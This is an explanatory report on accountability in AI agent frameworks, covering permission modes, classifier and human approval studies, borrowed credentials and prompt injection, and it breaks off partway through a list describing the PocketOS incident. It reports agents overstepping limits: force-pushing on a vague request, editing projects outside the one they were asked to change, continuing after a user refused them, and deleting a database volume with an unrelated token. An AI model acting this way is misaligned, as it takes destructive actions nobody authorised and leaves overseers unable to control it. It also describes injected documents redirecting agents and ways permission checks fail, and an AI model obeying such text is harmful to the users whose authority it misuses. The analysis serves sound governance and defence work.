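# Accountability failures in AI agent frameworks: autonomy, tools, skills and subagents

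## What an agent framework adds, and what accountability requires

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, memory, skills and the means to start other agents. A language model on its own only produces text, but a framework can use that text to trigger a web search, a database change or a bank transfer, and the process can run for some time before a person checks it. The model and framework together are usually called an "AI agent". Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both built mainly for programming. The term has no settled meaning, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

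Accountability for an action requires an identifiable person or organisation that authorised it, can explain it, could have stopped it and must answer for it. Each of these conditions is harder to meet when software chooses its own next step, and how much harder depends on the details of the framework.

### From drafting a reply to paying the bill

A company might receive a few hundred supplier invoices a month, including one by email for £4,180 of office chairs, due in 30 days. A clerk pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a reply confirming receipt. The clerk reads the chatbot's draft, corrects the supplier's name and sends it. If the reply promises the wrong payment date, it will be easy to establish that the clerk sent it.

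Now suppose the company gives the same work to an agent that may use the same language model but can read the accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders, write to the accounting system and schedule transfers. The email arrives at seven in the morning. By the time the clerk starts work, the agent has matched the chairs to an order, recorded the invoice, scheduled the payment and written to the supplier.

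An agent framework removes the person between a model's text and its consequences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, describes the difference in terms of harm. A chatbot often does damage through a human who acts on its output, while an agent can do damage directly. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes the difference in terms of authority, meaning what an agent is allowed to do. An agent allowed only to summarise a customer's letter is a different system from one allowed to answer it, even if both use the same model.

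### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism as OpenAI built it for Codex. Applied to the invoice, it goes like this:

1. **Goal.** Someone asks the agent to process the morning's invoices.
2. **Context.** The framework assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, facts about the computer it is running on, and the request itself.
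3. **Model output.** The framework sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "look up the purchase order for these chairs".
4. **Tool call.** The framework, not the model, carries out the request.
5. **Result.** The framework appends the tool's output to the prompt.
6. **Next step.** The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final message instead of another tool call.

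Bolin defines a turn as everything from the user's input to that final message. A turn could contain hundreds of tool calls, and control returns to the user when it ends.

The model's output in step 3 is only a request. Before it is executed, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access) can use software outside the model to allow or block the action. Engineers call this software a policy layer. An instruction in the prompt to pay nothing above £5,000, by contrast, only influences what the model is likely to request.

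The user writes only part of what the model receives in this loop. Codex ranks the prompt's contents by role, with system messages first, then developer, user and assistant messages. OpenAI's server controls the system message, and the software on the user's side supplies the tools and the other standing instructions. So even with one agent and one clerk, the text that led to a payment may have come from the model's provider, the framework's developer, the company's IT team and the clerk. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation, so the prompt is a poor record of events.

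### What autonomy, tools, skills and subagents add

Longer autonomy means more repetitions of the loop before a person steps in. Developers want it because an assistant that needs approval for every lookup doesn't save much work. With more autonomy, an agent that used to match one invoice at a time can be asked to clear the month's invoices before the books close. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It also cautions that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

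Tools are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Many need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets software act under some identity. IMDA sorts tools by reach (a sealed test environment, the organisation's internal systems, outside services) and by whether they only read data or also write it. The invoice agent reads data when it looks up an order and writes data when it schedules a transfer. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format, so developers don't have to build each connection from scratch. Some agents operate a browser or a whole computer instead of using purpose-built tools, which gives them roughly the same reach as the person who uses it.

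A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Anthropic introduced skills because agents had general ability but often lacked the expertise for real work, according to its *Building agents with Skills* (2026). Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes each skill as a folder with a main text file. When the agent starts, the framework puts only the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. If the model's output indicates that a skill is relevant, the agent reads the full file and may then open other files or run the scripts. For example, a company could write a skill that explains how it matches invoices to orders, with a script that checks tax numbers, and every agent in its finance department could load it. The department could also download such a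 skill written by someone outside the company.

Subagents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Splitting the work can improve performance, because each agent specialises and several can run at once. IMDA describes three common arrangements: a sequence in which each agent's output feeds the next, a supervisor that coordinates specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. An invoice agent might start one subagent to read PDFs, another to match orders and a third to schedule payments. This creates a delegation chain from the person who made the request, through each agent, to the action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that operators cannot always see these chains.

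### Five levels of autonomy

Agents called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they involve their users. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. The last column here applies their levels to the invoice agent.

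| Level | User's role | What the user does | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk opens each invoice and asks for the matching order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over its work | The agent handles routine invoices, the clerk the disputed ones |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent plans the payment run and asks which suppliers come first |
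| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays, and asks only about invoices above £5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything |

To show that the level is a design decision, Feng and colleagues described how one imaginary research agent, with the same model, tools and request, would behave at all five levels. A highly capable agent can be at level 1 if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run at level 5 on simple, well-defined work. An older scale, by Morris and colleagues in 2023, ties higher autonomy to more advanced AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents the two scales together. Their labels are easy to confuse because the "consultant" is the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale and the human in Feng and colleagues' scale.

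The user-role scale has been used in some other work. Staufer and colleagues required at least level 2 for inclusion in their index, though this is not independent endorsement, because Kevin Feng is an author of both the scale and the index. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and applies stricter governance controls to the higher ones.

An agent's autonomy level leaves out much that matters for accountability, including what the agent can access. A level 5 agent that only reads purchase orders is probably less worrying than a level 3 agent with access to the bank. IMDA therefore treats "action-space", the range of actions open to an agent, as a separate dimension from autonomy. But action-space doesn't distinguish what an agent is authorised to do from what it is able to do. If the finance director sets a limit of £5,000 and the payment tool accepts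 any amount, the agent has authority for £5,000 and the ability to send far more. The autonomy level also doesn't show whether a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another agent. A subagent may therefore consult its user, or wait for its approval, without any person knowing.

### Five questions

The definition of accountability becomes usable when it turns into questions that someone can put to a particular agent and a particular action.

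1. **Who owns the agent?** The owner is the named person or team who answers for it and can change, suspend or retire it.
2. **What did it have authority to do?** The answer should state limits that existed before the action, not a justification that somebody composed afterwards.
3. **What did it do?** Answering this takes an audit trail, a record of what people or agents requested, what the system allowed and what then happened, kept where the agent cannot alter it.
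4. **Who could stop or undo it?** Stopping and undoing are different powers. An off-switch does nothing for a transfer that has already cleared.
5. **Who answers for the harm and repairs it?** This covers explanation, compensation and the correction of whatever went wrong.

A company can remain accountable for an agent that is unreliable. Suppose the supplier sends the chair invoice again under a new number and the agent pays it twice. At a well-run company, the head of accounts payable owns the agent, the payment is within a written limit, and the log records both transfers and the failed duplicate check. A clerk suspends the agent and asks the supplier for the money back. The company absorbs any loss it cannot recover and fixes the check.

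The reverse case is easier to miss. Another company's agent pays every invoice correctly for a year, using the login of an employee who left in March. No one remembers agreeing that it could make payments. The agent is reliable, but the company could not answer the first two questions, and no one will have a reason to ask them until a payment goes wrong.

Accountability is also distinct from security, which concerns attackers and the weaknesses they exploit, because an agent can be unaccountable with no attacker present. In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list accountability risks separately from privilege, configuration, behaviour and structural risks. They give a hypothetical close to the invoice example, in which several agents cooperate to approve payments and the outcome is wrong, although nobody has attacked the system. Planning, retrieval and execution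 agents each made part of the decision within a narrow scope, and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to determine which component or design choice caused the error. CISA (2026), the American agency among the co-authors, also listed "accountability gaps" as a separate risk when it announced the guidance.

Thoughtworks describes a harder case, with no attacker and no broken rule. A procurement agent stays within its financial limit but accepts contract terms that expose the company to risk for years. The second question then has a clear answer, but software limits can't settle the fifth question, because whoever wrote the limits failed to capture what the company cared about.

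### The claim to test

A common complaint about agent frameworks is that they provide capabilities by default but leave these five questions to whoever deploys them. Stack Overflow's *From capabilities to responsibilities*, reprinted from O'Reilly Media, similarly argues that the industry has invested heavily in what agents can do and far less in the infrastructure for authority, constraint and accountability. In its example, a trading agent's capability is "can execute equity trades", and a statement of responsibility would add a limit of $50,000 per order, a restriction to highly liquid shares and a maximum daily loss. The article argues for a particular architecture and does not measure the industry.

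The vendors' own documents partly support this. According to Bolin, the sandbox that Codex describes to the model, which limits what commands can touch, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic advises users to install skills from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, which leaves the audit to the installer. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, though a control may exist without being publicly documented.

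Some evidence counts against the view that agents run without oversight by default. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action through a permission prompt. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business and developer customers, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and 73% had a human involved in some way, while only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These figures come from one provider, Claude made the classifications, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where undoing a mistake is often easier than recovering a payment. The evidence bears mostly on the fourth question, because a permission prompt lets someone stop an action but doesn't establish who owns the agent or who will repay the supplier.

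Part of the claim is also trivially true. A framework developer such as OpenAI cannot know who runs accounts payable at each company that uses its framework, so no framework could come with the first question answered. The complaint matters only if frameworks also omit, or leave switched off, the features a deployer would need to answer such questions: software-enforced limits, a tamper-resistant record, a way to halt a subagent along with its parent, and a place to name an owner. That may be true of skills but not tools, or of one product but not another.

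A missing control is not always a defect. The Stack Overflow article acknowledges that its own design delays every consequential action, requires someone to write and maintain contracts, and would often be excessive for a low-risk assistant. Most of the design is probably unnecessary for an agent that summarises meeting notes, but it is necessary for one that pays suppliers.

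## Autonomy when no one is reviewing each step

An agent works unreviewed when no person looks at its actions before they take effect. Unreviewed work tends to result from a long task, a timer, an automatic trigger or a default setting, all of which occur in Anthropic's Claude Code. Companies probably don't often decide outright to let agents work this way.

### How an agent comes to work alone

Long tasks create demand for agents that can work without approval at each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged in March 2026 that users couldn't start a large task and walk away while Claude Code asked them to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

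Users can reduce interruptions by changing the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions go ahead without a prompt. In Anthropic's documentation, manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. "Accept edits" mode lets the agent edit, move and delete files in its working folder. Auto mode sends most of the riskier actions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one. An agent that runs without prompts may be under very tight control or almost none. Bypass mode drops nearly all prompts and checks, whereas "don't ask" mode never prompts but refuses every action that would have needed approval, so the agent can do only what is harmless or what someone listed beforehand.

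Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Approval of each action was formerly the default, but a user or administrator now has to choose it.

A scheduled job may have nobody at the keyboard even when it starts. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that starts at two every morning, takes the top bug from a list, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague can accept or reject. The agent runs on Anthropic's servers, so the user's laptop can be closed. The fix does not take effect until a person merges it. An agent that pays invoices on a schedule has no equivalent step unless someone builds one.

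Other software can also start the agent. A monitoring system can call it when errors pass a threshold, or a new pull request can trigger it. If a company connected its invoice agent to the accounts mailbox this way, a supplier could start a payment run by sending an email. Anthropic guards against one danger by labelling text that arrives with such a call as untrusted data, which the agent should not obey unless the saved prompt tells it to.

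The user makes most of the decisions about a scheduled job when setting it up. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation described runs with no approval prompts. A later version says a run may sometimes stop to wait for the user, but the user still cannot pick a permission mode. The job's reach depends on the code repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as Slack) that the user gives it. All of the user's connectors are included unless the user removes them, and the agent can use them to write as well as read. According to Anthropic, a job on the user's own computer instead takes on the user's existing permission settings unless the user changes them, so a mode chosen for convenience while sitting at the screen can still apply when the job runs at night.

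Someone may not check the work afterwards either. The run history marks a job as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, but Anthropic warns that this status doesn't show whether the agent did the work. The user has to open the transcript to find out.

### Why approval becomes a reflex

A permission prompt works as a control only if the person answering it can tell a good request from a bad one, and often the prompt doesn't show enough for that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in deployed products show a single-line raw command. Prompts for file edits tend to show the text before and after the change, and some products ask for approval of a whole plan, but users see these more detailed prompts less often.

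It can be hard to tell what even a short command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The study covers 290 incident reports, and user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted in both groups. Incident reports cover only what went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prompts work.

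The person also has to know what the agent is doing and why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do something else.

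Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster, and another described abandoning review altogether with three hours left before a deadline. These are self-reports, and actual habits are probably worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

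A user who approves forty test runs and file edits in a row has probably been right each time, but the next prompt takes just as long to read as the first. Reading helps only when a request is bad, so users can easily get into the habit of approving without reading. If a tired user then chooses "Always Allow", that approval becomes a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants.

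People may save their attention for the requests that matter. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, they should notice a plainly dangerous command among the routine ones.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the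 tester approved it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. That leaves 137 commands that both rejected and 110 that both allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
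|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both, and either one could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

Human review adds even less than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only 6. That is a small number to draw conclusions from, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, which these testers rarely did.

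The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points and don't track anyone as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster. Still, the drop fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues.

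### What the usage figures count

Anthropic published data from real use alongside the experiment. The percentages look comparable but have different denominators.

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts in Claude Code |
| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent put to the user for approval |
| 62% | Users, counting anyone who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
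| 25% | Interactive sessions, counting those that started in bypass mode |
| 6.3% against 2.4% | Sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, counting those with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for (manual approval against auto mode) |

The 97% approval rate (93% in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) is weak evidence on its own of whether people read prompts. If 97% of prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is better evidence, since users clearly do push back when they have something readable to review. But a user may reject a plan because it is poor, not because they spotted a danger.

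The 62% includes anyone who has clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it doesn't mean that most users work without prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. Neither figure includes scheduled jobs.

The last row covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at or above that level appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

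### How much the comparison supports

One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison, and announced the results together with the change they justified. The experiment's strengths are that the testers didn't know what it was measuring, an outside vendor recorded their answers, and people and the classifier judged the same commands.

Anthropic did not report the classifier's false alarm rate in the experiment. Without it, the catch rate means little, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands and be useless. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate still holds, the classifier does not achieve its catch rate by constantly blocking harmless actions.

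The testers had nothing at stake. An engineer whose own production system could go down might well read more carefully than someone paid to work through a stranger's code. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and 13.6% is a poor estimate for an expert protecting a system they know.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent experiment, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants asked to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or sum involved,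 and overreaching requests were common. Some were also mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so participants may have refused them to save money as much as to prevent overreach. People can evidently block more overreach when prompts are short, few and readable, though they still let through about four in ten of these actions.

Yan also tested whether people get stricter when a model filters the prompts first. In that group, the model handled 8 harmless actions itself and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 prompts. The setup differed from Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier blocks actions itself, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that cutting prompts from 18 to 10 is enough to restore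 attention.

The data from real use are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may keep manual approval because their work is risky. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts helped. The flagging could also distort the result. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones among flagged sessions would fall even if auto mode was no safer.

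*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found that the classifier missed more dangerous actions when the researchers deliberately made it unclear what the user had authorised. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its defences. He is most worried about prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text as an instruction. In his example, the agent follows test instructions to run an innocent-looking package, which then sends out all the data it can reach.

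There is good evidence that, in practice, routine approval of shell commands stops few dangerous ones. It is much less clear how much auto mode reduces harm in ordinary work. Any reduction is also relative to people who approve actions out of habit. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

### If a classifier approves, who approved?

According to Anthropic, harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project go ahead immediately. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second pass with written reasoning.

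Most approvals therefore come with no stated reason. A person who clicks "approve" usually doesn't give one either, but someone can ask that person later.

In an early test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The log would show the force-push as an allowed action, but the user could truthfully say they had never asked for it.

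Several people contributed to that approval, but none of them approved the force-push itself. Anthropic wrote the classifier's standard rules, and an administrator may have added to them or left them alone. The user wrote a vague request and, if they never changed the default, didn't choose the classifier. When auto mode launched, Anthropic described it as making permission decisions "on your behalf", which suggests that the user approves them. Anthropic is more careful in its documentation for scheduled jobs, where it specifies that the saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. An action at two in the morning may therefore go ahead without anyone's consent, and the resulting commit or message still carries the user's name.

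A classifier can't compensate a supplier or explain itself to a regulator. Saying "the classifier approved it" explains how an action got through, but not who gave the classifier the power to approve it.

Defenders of the change reply that the person is now accountable for the boundaries: what the agent can access, which actions are off limits and which mode it runs in. This argument has considerable merit. If people were catching fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, their approvals gave a company someone to blame but little protection. A limit that someone sets in advance, while rested and thinking about the whole job, is better evidence of authority than many hurried approvals. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of practitioners said they constrain their agents before the work starts.

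The boundary has to exist in software, though. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes, the classifier will block pushes. But Anthropic warns that this boundary can disappear if the framework drops the message when it shortens the conversation. A deny rule in the settings applies in every mode.

Someone also has to be willing to set the rules. A third group in Yan's experiment, 35 people, wrote their own before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up. They then blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 40%, a lower share than people with no rules blocked. Of the 148 that went through, participants approved 133 on the spot, and only 15 ran automatically under an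 "allow" rule.

So the rules failed mostly because people declined to commit to any. The result is limited because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and because the gap between it and the group with model-filtered prompts was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A company with a security team would also presumably write firmer rules than a member of the public with a few minutes to spare. But giving people a way to set boundaries does not guarantee that they will set them.

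A firm boundary can still fail to capture what the user wanted. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, without breaking any rule. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued a different way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals.

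The reply works when a named person has set the limits, knows that nobody will review the agent's steps within them, and accepts responsibility for what it does, including the classifier's mistakes. If a head of accounts payable lets the invoice agent pay known suppliers overnight, she is responsible for a duplicate payment even if it went out while she was asleep. If the company had just left a default switched on, it would still owe its supplier and its auditors an explanation, but nobody there could say who had decided to let the agent pay unsupervised.

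A company could still keep prompts for the few actions it most fears, such as a payment to a new bank account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a user can write "ask" rules that force a prompt even in auto mode. Fewer prompts are probably not enough, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The company would also have to explain in each prompt, in plain words, what the action will do and, as Salerno and colleagues propose, whether anyone can undo it.

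## Tool access through borrowed credentials

A limit on what an agent may do has little effect if the agent holds a credential that allows more. Agents often act in outside systems with borrowed credentials, such as the user's login or a token a colleague created for another job. The outside system checks whether the credential is valid and what it permits, but it usually can't check what anyone asked the agent to do.

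### From the model's output to the payment

Suppose the model has matched the invoice for office chairs to an order, and its next output is a request to pay the supplier £4,180. The request then passes through several pieces of software:

1. **Request.** The model outputs the name of a tool, "schedule payment", with the supplier, amount and date.
2. **Framework.** The framework reads the request. If the company has a policy layer, it checks the request against the company's rules.
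3. **Connector.** A connector, the program that links the framework to the accounting system, turns the request into a message that the system accepts.
4. **Credential.** The connector attaches a credential, often a token that someone saved when setting up the agent.
5. **Check.** The accounting system identifies the account behind the token and looks up whether that account may schedule payments.
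6. **Change.** The system schedules the payment, records it under that account's name and returns a confirmation.

The check in step 5 establishes whose credential is being used (authentication) and whether that account may schedule payments (authorisation). It doesn't check what task the agent was given, so the accounting system would accept the same message if the clerk had only asked the agent for a list of unpaid invoices.

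When a clerk pays an invoice, she decides on the payment, logs in and clicks the button herself. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that with an agent, the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be different. They reviewed 89 sources and conclude that a valid credential is therefore not enough. Something should check at each call whether the right person authorised this action for this task.

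For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector is an MCP server, which gives any compatible framework a list of its tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories and research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host computers. According to TinyFish, MCP's authorisation rules as of June 2025 tie each token to one server and call for the narrowest permissions needed. A token tied to one server can't be used elsewhere, but it may still let the agent delete everything that server manages.

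### Why agents borrow credentials

Operating systems generally give a program the rights of the user who runs it, so an agent that a clerk starts on a laptop runs with the clerk's rights. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, notes that coding agents also inherit the cloud credentials and database connections already on the machine. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which is authority a program has because of where it runs rather than because someone granted it for the task.

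To give an agent its own identity, someone has to create an account, choose its permissions and fix the errors when a permission is missing. Reusing a login that already works avoids these steps. An agent on a company server has no user's login to inherit, so developers often give it a service account, an identity meant for software. If several agents and scheduled jobs share that account, it needs enough permissions for all of them, so each can do anything the others can.

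With either shortcut, the log fails to identify the agent that acted. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's login, the accounting system records the agent's payments as scheduled by the clerk. If it uses a shared service account, the log records that account's name, which identifies neither the agent nor the person who made the request. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that naming the right agent is not enough, because nobody can sanction an agent. The record must also trace the action to the person who authorised it and show that the authorisation was still valid at the time.

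One advantage of borrowing the user's rights is that the agent can't do more than the user could. A clerk with no access to payroll can't reach it through an agent that uses her login, but she might be able to through one that uses a shared service account that also runs payroll reports.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

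The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the user and the company, and it could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. The discussion post *Confused Deputy* traces the fault to how the file name was passed to the compiler. The user passed the name without any permission attached, and the system silently used the compiler's permission instead.

Hardy considers having the compiler refuse certain directory names, but the directory's name didn't exist when the engineers wrote the code, and some requests to write there might be legitimate. His paper's subtitle points to another remedy, capabilities, which are references to files or other resources that carry permission to use them. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which he didn't have.

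An agent that reads documents is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a fraudster emails a company a PDF with a false new bank account for its chair supplier and a request to update the records. The fraudster has no right to edit those records, but the agent can do so with the company's credential. If the model treats the text in the PDF as an instruction, the accounting system receives a well-formed request with a valid token, and the next payment to the supplier goes to the fraudster.

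Surapani and colleagues therefore describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted text causes an agent to act with the user's authority. Bucci and colleagues call it "confused deputy 2.0" and note that the attack breaks no access rule. An agent is also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which received the file name in a known place. A model receives the clerk's request and the supplier's PDF as one text and may treat part of the PDF as part of the request.

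If prompt injection is a failure of authority, training the model to resist it is only part of the answer. Surapani and colleagues want the check at each tool call to cover both the agent's authority and the source of the content behind the action. A payment tool could then reject any new bank details that came from an email. The same rule would not work for an invoice amount, which has to come from the supplier's document, so someone must decide which details outsiders may influence.

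### Permission that outlives its reason

Suppose the company gave the invoice agent a token in January to import old supplier records. The import took a week, but the token still works in October. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for actions that go ahead on valid credentials after their purpose has ended.

The problem arises because the person issuing a credential may think carefully about who needs it and why, but the system later checks only that it is still valid. By then, a clerk may have moved to another department or the company may have dropped a supplier. A person who loses authority halfway through a job usually stops, but an agent continues unless something stops it.

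Bucci and colleagues argue that authority should end when its justification does. An expiry date only partly achieves this, because a token that lasts a year could lose its justification within a week. Cancelling a credential can also go wrong. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns users of Prisma's database service that creating a new connection string doesn't disable the old one, so anyone who still has the old string can read and write the whole database.

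Attackers also target stored credentials. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, which hosts other companies' software, and decrypted variables customers had stored there. Such variables often include database passwords and cloud credentials, according to Datta. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Incident Report* that at most about 100,000 workspaces were affected. Six months earlier, a Railway customer had lost a database because of a leftover token, though no one had stolen it.

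### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database PocketOS's customers were using. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names an AWS key. But both the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describe a Railway API token, and they were in a much better position to know. Their statements together give this sequence:

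1. Crane created a token for adding and removing custom domains through Railway's command-line tool. The token stayed in a file on the user's machine.
2. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
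4. It looked for a token and found the one for domains in a file unrelated to its task.
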